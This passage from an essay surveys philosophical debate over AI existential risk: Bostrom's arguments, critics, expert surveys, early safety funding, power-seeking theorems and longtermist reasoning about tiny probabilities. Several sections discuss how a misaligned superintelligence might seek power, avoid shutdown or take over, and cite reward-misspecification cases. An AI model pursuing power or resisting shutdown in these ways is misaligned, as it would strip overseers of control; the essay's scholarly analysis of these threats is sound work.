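From the impersonal perspective, the timing of superintelligence matters mainly because it affects existential risk. Bostrom distinguished risks that build up over time, such as an asteroid strike or nuclear war, from risks that come from a single transition, such as crossing a minefield. Moving quickly reduces the first kind, but running across a minefield twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. He thought that creating superintelligence might be such a transition, and that several decades of preparation would make it much safer. He also considered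 an existential catastrophe in any one decade very unlikely, so waiting ten years would add little risk in the meantime. He therefore judged, tentatively, that faster progress in computer hardware was undesirable.

A drawback of delay, from the person-affecting perspective, is that people who die before the technology arrives miss its benefits, as Bostrom had noted in 2003. In the book he concluded that this perspective favours faster hardware and many other risky technologies, because people's better chance of living to see the benefits would probably outweigh any increase in existential risk.

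He gave no numbers for this comparison, but made-up ones show how the two perspectives can lead to different conclusions. Suppose building superintelligence now carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and ten years of preparation would lower that to 15%. Over that decade, other existential dangers would add a 1% risk, and about 8% of the people now alive would die of ordinary causes.

| | Build now | Wait ten years |
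|---|---|---|
| Chance that humanity survives | 80% | 84% |
| Chance that a person alive today survives to benefit | 80% | 77% |

Someone who cares about humanity's whole future waits, while someone who cares only about giving people now alive a vastly longer life goes ahead, even though they agree on every probability. If preparation lowered the risk to 10% instead, both would wait, since a person alive today would then have an 82% chance of that longer life. From the person-affecting perspective, delay can therefore be worthwhile, but only up to a limit that depends on how quickly safety work reduces the risk.

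In *Superintelligence 27 pathways and enablers*, a session of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant wondered whether the book's advice would hold for people who think that only those now alive, or only those close to them, matter. The participant said it was a very common view that nobody has a duty to bring people into existence.

Bostrom ended *Superintelligence* by describing "our principal moral priority" as reducing existential risk and reaching a future that makes compassionate and joyful use of the resources of space. He qualified this in brackets with "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective". People who quote the claim without this qualification make it sound like a finding about morality in general. He also wrote that he wasn't prescribing fanaticism, in the everyday sense, and asked readers to hold on to common sense and good humour.

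Bostrom's practical advice was modest. He recommended more analysis, a network of careful donors and technical work on safety, and he preferred measures that people with many different moral views could accept. He also argued that because a project to build superintelligence endangers everyone on Earth, it is only fair that everyone get a share of the benefits if it succeeds.

### Endorsements and doubts

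The book came out on 3 July 2014, according to the EA Forum's *Superintelligence (book)* page. Within about a month, Elon Musk had recommended it on Twitter, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, endorsed it for the publisher, calling Bostrom's case persuasive. Bostrom thanks both men in the acknowledgements for extensive discussions, along with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of the AI company DeepMind, so neither was a complete outsider. That December, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. He had published a similar warning with Russell and others two months before the book appeared.

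The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, sponsored a reading group on Bostrom's book. It met online every Monday from 15 September 2014, as its organiser announced in *Superintelligence reading group*. Some philosophers accepted Bostrom's scenario but looked for reasons it might turn out well. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, thought it "worth taking very seriously", but argued that an AI that had to learn complicated goals would also have to reason about them, and that this reasoning might be ethical. Some people who welcomed radical technology also objected. An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) called Bostrom's idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit", because he treated risk as a threat.

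The computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned whether greater intelligence would bring a matching increase in power. Bostrom had observed that a fairly small improvement in brains gave humans control of the planet. Davis replied, in a review quoted in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 8*, that Bostrom had ignored a much larger increase in brain size and complexity earlier in evolution, which brought no comparable jump in power. One good example of brains leading to dominance is weak support for a general rule.

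In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers later made this doubt more concrete by pointing out that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. Until machines can run the whole chain from mining to manufacturing, they argued, a superintelligence would have good reason to keep humans around, and each step towards full automation would give people a chance to intervene. Bostrom would presumably answer that a superintelligence could start with very little, since he thought a single cooperative human might be enough to help it build its own machinery. The two sides disagree about how far planning and persuasion can substitute for factories, and neither has direct evidence. If Richards and colleagues are right, a takeover would probably be slower and more visible than Bostrom feared, though it could still happen once automation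 was complete.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that people who fear AI attribute to intelligence itself an urge to dominate that came from human evolution. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he also found it absurd that an AI could be brilliant enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to understand what its makers had meant. The first point is hard to use against Bostrom, who agreed that intelligence doesn't come with any particular motive. His paperclip maker seeks resources because they are useful for making paperclips. The second point confuses understanding an instruction with caring about it. Bostrom's AI might know what its programmers had wanted and have no reason to do it. Pinker's argument works better against people who assume that engineers would hand over control without testing the system.

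### "More than 25 years"

Most other critics thought the problem was far away. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in November 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to find out whether the field agreed. Bostrom had cited surveys in which the median respondent gave even odds of human-level AI by about 2040, but Etzioni thought these were surveys of the wrong people. In March 2016 he asked 193 distinguished researchers, the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, when they expected superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. Eighty of them (41%) replied.

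| Answer | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0 | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 6 | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 54 | 67.5% |
| Never | 20 | 25% |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity". The results don't support that headline, because he had asked only when superintelligence would arrive. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe pointed out in a reply that the question didn't mention danger. The most popular answer covered everything from 26 years to many centuries, so it was consistent with Bostrom's view that an intelligence explosion might still be many decades off. The survey shows that hardly any of these researchers expected superintelligence before 2041.

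That consensus has held up poorly. The respondents were right to rule out superintelligence in the first ten years, since none had arrived by March 2026. But AI systems now write most of the code at leading AI companies and have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and many researchers no longer consider superintelligence a distant prospect. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the respondents who gave their names, left Google in 2023 and began warning publicly about the dangers. These developments don't prove Bostrom right about what a superintelligence would do, but they remove the most common reason for ignoring the question. Brooks's estimate of a few hundred years now looks like a very poor guide to when people should start preparing.

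### Early funding

Funding followed within months of the book's publication. In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. That summer the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects. Part of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism. Musk also helped found OpenAI in December 2015. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave about $5.5 million to launch a centre for AI safety research led by Russell at the University of California, Berkeley.

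Open Philanthropy made its largest early bet in March 2017, when it committed $30 million to OpenAI over three years. Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, and the influence this would give it over a possible leader in the field, rather than from the research the money would fund. It also disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei, an OpenAI researcher who was advising Open Philanthropy, and was engaged to Amodei's sister.

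In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of "transformative" AI, with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, at 10% or more within 20 years. A rough calculation shows why even a modest probability could justify a large grant. A leading malaria charity was saving one life per $7,500, so $30 million would save 4,000 people. With 7.5 billion people alive, the grant would save more lives in expectation if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about one in two million, without counting future generations.

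The same arithmetic applies to harm. If the grant raised the chance of extinction by one in two million, it would cause 4,000 deaths in expectation. Bostrom had given a reason to worry about this in his book, which describes a model of an AI race. In the model, teams that spend more on safety make slower progress, and adding competitors makes the outcome more dangerous because each team has less chance of winning and more reason to cut corners. Supporting OpenAI could therefore reduce risk by making one competitor more careful or increase it by making the race more intense. Utilitarian reasoning implies that it's very important which of these happens, but a donor has to work that out by other means.

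### Would a superintelligence question its own goals?

Most of the later philosophical criticism focused on the claims about goals. In 2021 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued that the standard argument conflates two notions of intelligence. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI, meaning AI that is better than humans in virtually every area, is possible and would be beyond human control. Its second premise is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, where intelligence means only skill at achieving goals. In their view, a system that outdoes humans at everything would also outdo them at moral reasoning, so it should be able to see that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong.

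Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that a superintelligence could think about its goals but would rarely have a reason to change them. An AI that wants paperclips and wonders whether to care about ecosystems instead would judge each option by the number of paperclips it leads to, and switching would usually mean fewer. It could understand that killing humans causes enormous suffering and be unmoved. He found an exception in the case where a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first AI adopts a new goal, and promises a huge number of paperclips if it does. The first AI would then get more paperclips by agreeing.

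This reply assumes that an AI could have a fixed final goal of this kind, and Häggström admitted that the reasoning is somewhat circular. The reply would fail if three contested philosophical claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and that discovering them would compel it to act on them. He called this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and was sceptical of it, but wouldn't give it a probability of zero.

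Even if Müller and Cannon are right, their argument doesn't show that superintelligence would be safe. An AI that discovered the true morality and obeyed it would spare humanity only if that morality required it to. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, the AI might make hedonium, as Häggström noted. The argument also doesn't rule out danger from systems that are superhuman at hacking or military planning but mediocre at ethics. If sound, though, it would remove a general reason for expecting a superintelligence to have alien goals, which should lower the estimated risk.

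### From useful power to seizing it

A more recent challenge accepts that power is useful for many goals and asks what follows. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers on the subject often merge:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- They are likely to pursue it to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded.

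The argument for catastrophe depends on the last claim, but most of the evidence supports the first. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI with several goals might show similar restraint.

The usual reply is that AI developers can't reliably give a system the right goals. They may reward the wrong thing. One agent, trained to minimise the number of visibly dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head. Or a system may learn a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests when it was put in a place full of keys. Thorstad accepts that such errors will continue, but he doubts that they show anything close to indifference to human extinction, and he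 notes that many of the examples involve very simple systems. For contrast, he asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research.

That conversation is weak evidence about what a powerful AI would do. It shows that the model could recognise and state the moral objection, but Häggström's paperclip maker could do that too. Still, it counts against the older worry that an AI would take a carelessly worded instruction literally because it did not understand what people meant.

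Some researchers have tried to prove that AI systems would tend to seek power. The best-known theorems, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, rely on counting. In a simplified case, an agent can shut down for good or end up in one of three other states, and it assigns a different value to each of the four. Of all the ways to arrange those values among the states, only a quarter give shutdown the highest value. In this sense, the agent does better by staying on under most sets of values. Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents of this kind would also tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

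Thorstad thinks the theorems fall well short of that conjecture. Turner and colleagues define power as being in a good position to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, and an AI devoted to helping people would want that too. He also thinks that counting states leads to absurd conclusions. If we replace the single shutdown state with a "Dreamland" of ten harmless states, in which the agent counts sheep forever, 10 of the 13 final states are harmless. By the same method, most agents would choose Dreamland, so the problem would have an absurdly easy solution. If a sophisticated agent would recognize the trick, then the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do.

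Thorstad's best objection is to the idea of shuffling values at random. He would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her. Many other arrangements of his values would favour robbing, blackmailing or murdering her, but it doesn't follow that he was ever likely to have one of them, because neither upbringing nor training produces values at random. How reassuring this is depends on how well training works, and people worried about alignment doubt that it works well.

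*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) made a formal argument for the other side the same year. It models a designer whose real preferences are too complicated to write down, and an AI that maximises an imperfect substitute. The paper calls the objectives it studies "consequentialist" because they reward outcomes, whatever actions led to them. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI pursuing almost any fixed objective of this kind produces a catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about their own preferences.

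The example of a robot explains the result fairly well. A robot that moves at random falls over and does no harm. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary score would rearrange the world to get the highest score, and hardly any of the possible rearrangements would suit people. The danger comes from competence, so limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something useful.

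The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Marklund and colleagues assume an AI that relentlessly maximises a fixed objective, while Thorstad questions whether the AI systems people build will behave like that. Experiments can partly answer his question. The theorem is also relevant to designing utilitarian machines, because an AI told to maximise total wellbeing, but given a slightly wrong definition of it, would fit the model closely. This supports Bostrom's reluctance to build a moral theory into a superintelligence.

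Thorstad's criticisms, if sound, show that a leading argument for catastrophe has a gap, not that AI is safe. He concludes that governments should want a stronger argument before giving the risk so much attention, and that causes such as poverty and global health become more attractive by comparison. How far a person should shift toward those causes depends partly on the moral view they started with. If the criticisms persuaded them that the risk was very low, someone who counts only people now alive might rank AI below many other problems, while a total utilitarian might still put it first.

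## 2019 to 2023: strong longtermism and the problem of tiny probabilities

Bostrom had worked out what total utilitarianism implies about extinction, but people who rejected that theory could dismiss his conclusions. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that a similar priority follows from a much wider range of moral views. They defend one claim about value and another about duty.

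The claim about value is that, in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. The far future starts roughly a century from now. Greaves and MacAskill have in mind a society or philanthropist deciding which causes to fund, and a person choosing a career. The claim is comparative, so near-term charity may still do a great deal of good. They use malaria nets as a benchmark, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

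### How much good $100 might do

If ten billion people live each century for a million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical mammal species, there will be $10^{14}$ future lives. Settling the solar system could raise that to $10^{27}$, and filling the Milky Way with digital minds could raise it to $10^{45}$. Because these figures differ by so many powers of ten, the expected number of lives depends mostly on the largest one that a person takes at all seriously. For instance, a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds $10^{32}$ expected lives. Greaves and MacAskill use $10^{24}$ as their main estimate and repeat their calculations with $10^{18}$ and $10^{14}$. The $10^{14}$ estimate excludes space settlement and digital minds.

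They acknowledge that there is no hard evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. They assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. That spending would lower the probability of catastrophe by one in 100,000, or one in a trillion ($10^{-12}$) per $100. Multiplying this last figure by the number of future lives gives the first row below.

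| Lives saved per $100, in expectation | $10^{24}$ future lives | $10^{18}$ | $10^{14}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Malaria nets (near-term benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the most cautious estimate of the future, only AI work beats bed nets, and the AI estimate has the least evidence behind it. The asteroid figures rest on astronomical surveys and known costs, but they fall far short of the figure for nets. Anyone who wants to accept strong longtermism without assuming space settlement therefore has to rely on two guesses about AI.

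*Against longtermism*, a critical essay by Vaden Masrani, quotes an earlier version of the paper that assumed $10^{15}$ future lives. The main estimate later grew a billionfold, but the guesses about AI and the conclusion stayed the same. Once the estimated number of future lives is large enough, its exact size hardly matters, and the conclusion depends mainly on the other inputs.

Those inputs also go out of date quickly. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote, the only major foundation focused on AI risk was spending under $30 million a year on it. They aren't sure whether strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects. Greaves and Tarsney later stressed in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish something fairly minimal, while many people associate longtermism with a more sweeping view.

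### From value to duty

Plenty of people think that morality sometimes permits, or even requires, doing less than the most good. Greaves and MacAskill's argument about duty is addressed to them:

1. When the stakes are very high, no serious moral constraint stands in the way and the personal sacrifice is fairly minor, people ought to choose an option close to the best.
2. The most important decisions people face today are like this.
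3. So in those decisions, people ought to choose an option close to the best, which (given the claim about value) means one close to the best for the far future.

The first premise is hard to reject outright. Even people who believe in rights usually think that a war can oblige citizens to give up luxuries or live apart from their families, and few agree with Kant that it is wrong to lie to save a friend's life.

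The second premise is true mainly of the paper's own examples. Moving a donation from one charity to another violates nobody's rights, but a government that bans a technology, or a company that builds one over other people's objections, may well violate someone's. Greaves and MacAskill deny that their argument would justify atrocities, partly because constraints against these are close to absolute and partly because there is nearly always a harmless way to achieve a similar long-term benefit. That seems right, but it also means the argument for a duty doesn't automatically extend from charity to coercive policy. Anyone who uses it to defend such a policy has to show separately that the policy respects people's rights or that the stakes justify overriding them.

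### Ord's one in ten

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. Misaligned AI contributed the most, at one in ten. He gave engineered pandemics one in thirty, nuclear war and climate change one in a thousand each, and asteroids one in a million. He warned that the true figures could easily be three times higher or lower. His AI estimate, a considered judgement like Bostrom's 25%, started from a common expert view that systems able to outperform people at almost every task had about an even chance of arriving within the century, so one in ten overall means about a one-in-five chance of catastrophe if they do arrive.

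Ord didn't want the case to depend on utilitarianism. Besides the people alive now and the value of the future, he appealed to a duty to the past, as Bostrom had. He borrowed Edmund Burke's idea of society as a partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn. In this view, a generation that let humanity die out would fail to pass on what thousands of generations had handed down. Ord also wrote about humanity as if it were a single agent that could be prudent or reckless, and compared it to an adolescent with new powers and little patience. His last reason was that Earth may be the only place with beings capable of understanding the universe.

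His estimate also changes the calculation for people who count only the living. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, $100 spent on AI safety saves an expected 0.008 lives among the 8 billion people now alive, about a third as many as the same money spent on nets. If the risk is 10% instead of 0.1%, and $1 billion still prevents 1% of the catastrophes, the figure rises to 0.8 lives, roughly thirty times as many as nets save. Both figures assume that the catastrophe would kill everyone, which an existential catastrophe need not do. The case for AI safety therefore depends on future generations at the lower risk estimate but not at the higher one.

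### Fanaticism and the mugger

Suppose someone can either save 1,000 lives for certain or take a gamble with a $10^{-20}$ chance of saving $10^{30}$ lives. The gamble saves $10^{10}$ lives in expectation, ten million times as many, so someone who maximises expected value must take it, even though it will almost certainly save no one and the thousand people will die. A person who took the gamble once a second would win, on average, about once every three trillion years. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the willingness to make such trades however small the probability.

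*Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a blog post by Yudkowsky, gave the problem its best-known form. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a compact way to write huge numbers: 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents made of 7.6 trillion threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger.

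Yudkowsky argued that the mugger's threat, though absurdly unlikely, is not unlikely enough to offset the stakes. On standard ways of formalising Occam's razor, a hypothesis becomes less probable as its shortest description gets longer. But the mugger needs only a few more symbols to name a vastly bigger number, so the stakes grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Commenters replied that paying might just as easily cause the deaths as prevent them. Another commenter answered that people keep their word slightly more often than chance would predict, and that with stakes this large, even a slight imbalance favours paying.

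Yudkowsky said he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay the mugger, but he couldn't name the rule that justified refusing, and he left the problem open. Part of his worry was practical. A person would instinctively dismiss the mugger, but an AI built to multiply probabilities by stakes would lack that instinct unless somebody worked out how to specify it.

### Reckless, timid or intransitive

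Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why it is hard to reject expected value reasoning for tiny probabilities. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. He then offers a hundred years with probability $0.999^2$, and so on. After 50,000 swaps you hold a ticket for $10^{50{,}000}$ years that has less than one chance in $10^{21}$ of working, and you die that night. To avoid this outcome, you have to refuse one of the swaps, even though each looks like an excellent deal because it multiplies the extra years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1 percent.

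Every theory of how to value gambles has to go wrong somewhere in this story:

- A *reckless* theory approves of the whole series, and so of giving up any certain good for a tiny enough chance of a big enough one. This is fanaticism under another name.
- A *timid* theory rejects some swap along the way, however large the prize and however slight the extra risk.
- An *intransitive* theory approves of each swap but denies that the last ticket is better than the first.

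Utilitarians who use expected value are reckless about creating good lives, because each extra life adds the same value and the total has no ceiling. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur, was unusual in saying publicly that he would accept gambles similar to the devil's. Beckstead and Thomas don't recommend recklessness either. They show that it conflicts with plausible principles for comparing gambles and leads to an obsession with infinity, in which any chance of an infinite reward beats every finite good.

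Wilkinson accepts the reckless option in *In defence of fanaticism* because he thinks the others are worse. He first tries to weaken the intuition against it by pointing out that people are bad with small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was one in 100 as when it was one in a million. This is a fair reason to distrust intuitions, but it applies equally to the intuition that each of the devil's swaps is a good deal.

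His stronger arguments are about what a non-fanatical theory would have to look like. Consider a rule that ignores any probability below one in a trillion. It would favor a chance just above that threshold of sparing somebody a headache over a chance just below it of saving everyone who will ever live. What the rule ignores also depends on how people describe a danger. A disaster with a one-in-a-million chance of happening this year has about a one-in-30-trillion chance of happening in any particular second, so the rule would ignore it if people assessed each second separately.

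The other common way to avoid the problem is to cap total value, so that extra lives matter less and less. Wilkinson objects that the right choice could then depend on what happened in ancient Egypt, so a policymaker might need to know about ancient history before deciding how much risk to take. In a made-up example, a world with $n$ good lives is worth $n/(n+1{,}000)$, which never reaches 1. If nobody else has ever lived, adding 1,000 lives for certain scores 0.5 and an even chance of adding 4,000 scores 0.4, so the certain option is better. If a million people lived and died long ago, the gamble is better, even though no present choice can affect those past lives.

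Some critics reject the use of formal decision theory in these cases. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a blog post by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, responds to Beckstead and Thomas by arguing that people can set the theory aside when values become huge without being irrational, since they did without it for nearly all of history. This is sensible for a person considering the devil's offer, but less helpful to a government choosing between malaria and AI safety, which still has to compare the two.

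None of these arguments makes fanaticism easy to accept. Each of the three options has a consequence that most people would reject if they encountered it first. It would be a mistake to treat fanaticism as refuted, but equally odd to base public spending on it while the question is this unsettled.

### Does the objection reach AI?

Anyone who puts the risk from AI at several per cent will think the comparison with Pascal's mugging is misplaced. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, an essay on the EA Forum, points out that people routinely act on one-in-a-million risks. Greaves and MacAskill note that cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries roughly that chance of death, and nobody calls helmets or seat belts fanatical. Yudkowsky himself later said that people working on existential risk shouldn't argue from tiny probabilities of large effects, because they have interventions with at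 least a medium chance of working.

But the probability of catastrophe isn't the number that matters for a decision. What matters is the chance that the decision changes the outcome. These can be very far apart:

| Decision | Assumed effect on the risk | Chance of making the difference |
|---|---|---|
| An international agreement | From 10% to 9% | 1 in 100 |
| $1 billion of safety spending | Greaves and MacAskill's estimate | 1 in 100,000 |
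| A $10,000 donation | The same, in proportion | 1 in 10 billion |

If the assumed effect is roughly right, the agreement is an ordinary gamble by the standards of public policy. The $1 billion is still ten times more likely to make a difference than wearing a helmet on a 35-mile ride. The donation's chance of making a difference is much closer to the tiny probabilities in Pascal's mugging, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that the objection may have some force when probabilities are that small.

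Even there, the argument for ignoring tiny probabilities goes a little too far. If 100,000 donors each ignore a one-in-ten-billion chance, together they turn down a one-in-100,000 chance that they would all consider worth taking. Voters are in a similar position. It seems better for a donor to ask whether the joint effort is worthwhile, and then whether to do a fair share of it.

In a related argument, the philosopher Bradley Monton defends ignoring tiny probabilities on the ground that people live only once, too briefly for their luck on long shots to even out. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral decisions, so luck does even out across all of them. This reply works for unrelated gambles but works badly for extinction, because everyone's efforts bear on the same event and there are no other humanities to average over.

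Estimates of the size of the future can also depend on tiny probabilities. The estimate of $10^{24}$ lives comes almost entirely from scenarios a sceptic might consider very unlikely. A person could agree that AI poses a 10% risk and that a treaty would lower it to 9%, and still be reasoning fanatically if they supported the treaty despite sacrifices so large that only a remote chance of galactic civilisation could justify them.

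### Cluelessness

Nobody in the year 1000 could have predicted how their choices would affect the present. Greaves and MacAskill imagine medieval longtermists, who would probably have missed the value of early science and might have spread Christianity by force instead. People today may be missing something just as important.

One version of this worry is fairly harmless. A trip to the shops may delay somebody's journey home, alter which child they conceive, and so change who is alive in five hundred years. But nobody has any reason to think these distant effects will be better if they go to the shops than if they stay at home, so the unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation.

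Good and bad effects don't cancel so neatly for AI safety, since there are specific reasons to expect both. Safety research could prevent a catastrophe, or it could make powerful systems easier to sell and so speed up a dangerous race. Greaves and MacAskill answer that it would be too pessimistic to insist that success is no more likely than backfiring. On their assumptions, if each $100 would either save or lose 100 lives, the figure from their most cautious estimate, the donation does more good than buying malaria nets when success is just 0.025 percentage points more likely than failure.

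This should worry the argument's supporters, even though it makes the argument look robust. Nobody can estimate the chance of backfiring to within a fortieth of a percentage point, so a difference too small to detect could change the recommendation from strongly for to strongly against.

Some philosophers therefore think a rational person with such thin evidence should hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. If AI safety work looks better than nets at one end of the range and worse at the other, neither option is definitely better. Greaves and MacAskill reply that no reasonable range extends far enough to make AI safety work look worse. For AI spending to save only 0.001 lives per $100, the future would have to contain just $10^{14}$ expected lives, the chance of an AI catastrophe would have to be 0.001%, and $1 billion would have to prevent only 0.001% of those catastrophes.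 They admit they are less sure of this reply than of their case against any single set of such pessimistic numbers.

Their reply is convincing about the size of the effect but less so about its direction. Informed people still disagree about whether some kinds of AI work, such as Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, did good or harm, and a reasonable range of estimates would surely include both. It is harder to imagine harm from other kinds, such as a test that detects deception in a model before its release. Cluelessness is a reason to prefer the second kind and to fund research that would settle the direction of the effect, but it isn't much of a reason to ignore the problem.

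### How effects fade

Even a successful intervention may not matter for long. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, a 2023 paper by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, models this by comparing two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes would yield about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on existential risk would raise by $p$ the probability that an intelligent civilisation exists a thousand years from now. Its expected value is

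$$p \times \int_0^{t_f} W(t)\, e^{-rt}\, dt$$

Here $W(t)$ is the value that civilisation produces per year at time $t$, where $t$ is counted from the end of those thousand years, and $t_f$ is when the universe can no longer support life. In Tarsney's main model, civilisation spreads outwards from Earth at a tenth of the speed of light, so $W$ grows with roughly the cube of time. The factor $e^{-rt}$ is the probability that no event has yet cancelled the difference the money made, where $r$ is the rate of such events per year. Such an event could be a later catastrophe, after which civilisation would be gone whether or not the money had been spent, or the evolution of a new intelligent species, after which civilisation would exist either way.

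Tarsney deliberately chose a very low value for $p$, $2 \times 10^{-14}$. With that figure, research on existential risk wins if $r$ is below about 0.000135, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years. A much simpler calculation shows how much depends on the stars. If civilisation stays on Earth with ten billion people, each enjoying one good year per year, the research wins only if

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{-14} \times 10^{10}}{r} > 10{,}000$$

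which requires nullifying events to be rarer than one every 50 million years. By contrast, with the 80,000 Hours guess that $100 billion would lower the risk by one percentage point, $p$ is $10^{-7}$, and the research wins even if such events happen about every ten years. The choice between these two values of $p$, which differ by a factor of five million, matters far more than anything else in the Earth-bound version.

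If humanity faced a 50% chance of extinction every century, as the astronomer Martin Rees once estimated for this one, $r$ would be around 0.007 and the research would be much worse than the alternative in Tarsney's main model. A persistently high risk makes survival less valuable, and Thorstad has since developed this point into a general criticism of longtermist calculations.

Nobody knows $r$, but averaging over its possible values favours longtermism, because even a small chance that civilisation becomes almost indestructible adds enough expected value to outweigh the other possibilities. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust for people willing to maximise expected value however small the probabilities. On some plausible views of the world, though, its advantage comes mostly from minuscule chances of astronomical payoffs, so answering the problem of fading effects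 raises the problem of fanaticism again.

### Happy people and small claims

Person-affecting theorists deny that failing to create happy people is a loss, so they give no weight to most of the numbers in Greaves and MacAskill's asteroid and pandemic calculations. Greaves and MacAskill accept this, but they treat AI differently because a future under a misaligned AI or a permanent dictator could still contain enormous numbers of conscious beings. If so, the choice is between better and worse lives for a large population that will exist anyway, which matters on most moral views. The argument also applies to pessimists who think that humanity's future will be bad on balance, since they too should want it to be less bad.

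This reply succeeds for the dictatorship but is weaker for the AI takeover. If the AI kills everyone and fills space with machines that feel nothing, no later population exists to be worse off, so the person-affecting theorist can count only the deaths of the 8 billion people alive today. If the machines do have feelings, they would be different individuals from the people who would otherwise have lived. Some person-affecting views refuse to compare two futures with different inhabitants, and Greaves and MacAskill reject those views as implausible for that reason. The reply therefore depends on a forecast about machine consciousness as well as on moral theory.

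The last objection is that many people's small claims cannot add up to outweigh one person's much larger claim. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon described a technician receiving painful electric shocks in a television station's transmitter room. Rescuing him would interrupt a football match for millions of viewers, and most people think that no number of viewers could justify leaving him there.

Future people's claims on a donor look small in the same way. Suppose $10,000 buys bed nets for 4,000 people and saves two or three of them, so that each recipient gains about a 1-in-1,600 chance of being saved. Suppose also that the same sum spent on AI safety gives each future person a 1-in-10-billion chance of benefiting. Someone who compares claims one at a time, and refuses to add up very small ones, will buy the nets.

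Greaves and MacAskill answer that this would also excuse people from voting, joining a protest, cutting their emissions or fighting the Nazis, since one person's contribution to each barely changes anybody else's prospects. These examples show that tiny benefits to many people can create a duty. But the dispute is about passing up a chance to save many identifiable lives, and, as they acknowledge in a footnote, none of the examples involves doing that.

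The comparison is different for a government, because a treaty that lowered the risk of extinction from 10% to 5% would give every living person a 1-in-20 chance of being saved from an early death. That gives each person a far stronger claim than anyone sleeping under a bed net has. Limits on aggregation therefore weaken the case for a small donation to AI safety much more than the case for a treaty, if the treaty would lower the risk by that much.

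## 2020 to 2026: disputes over how much reducing risk is worth

Preventing a catastrophe this century saves the whole future only if nothing else destroys humanity afterwards. Thorstad, the philosopher who later questioned whether AI systems would seize power, based a broad criticism of longtermist calculations on this point. He accepted total utilitarianism and expected value for the sake of argument but disputed the forecasts used in the calculations, so his criticism applies even to people who share Bostrom's ethics.

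### What one safer century is worth

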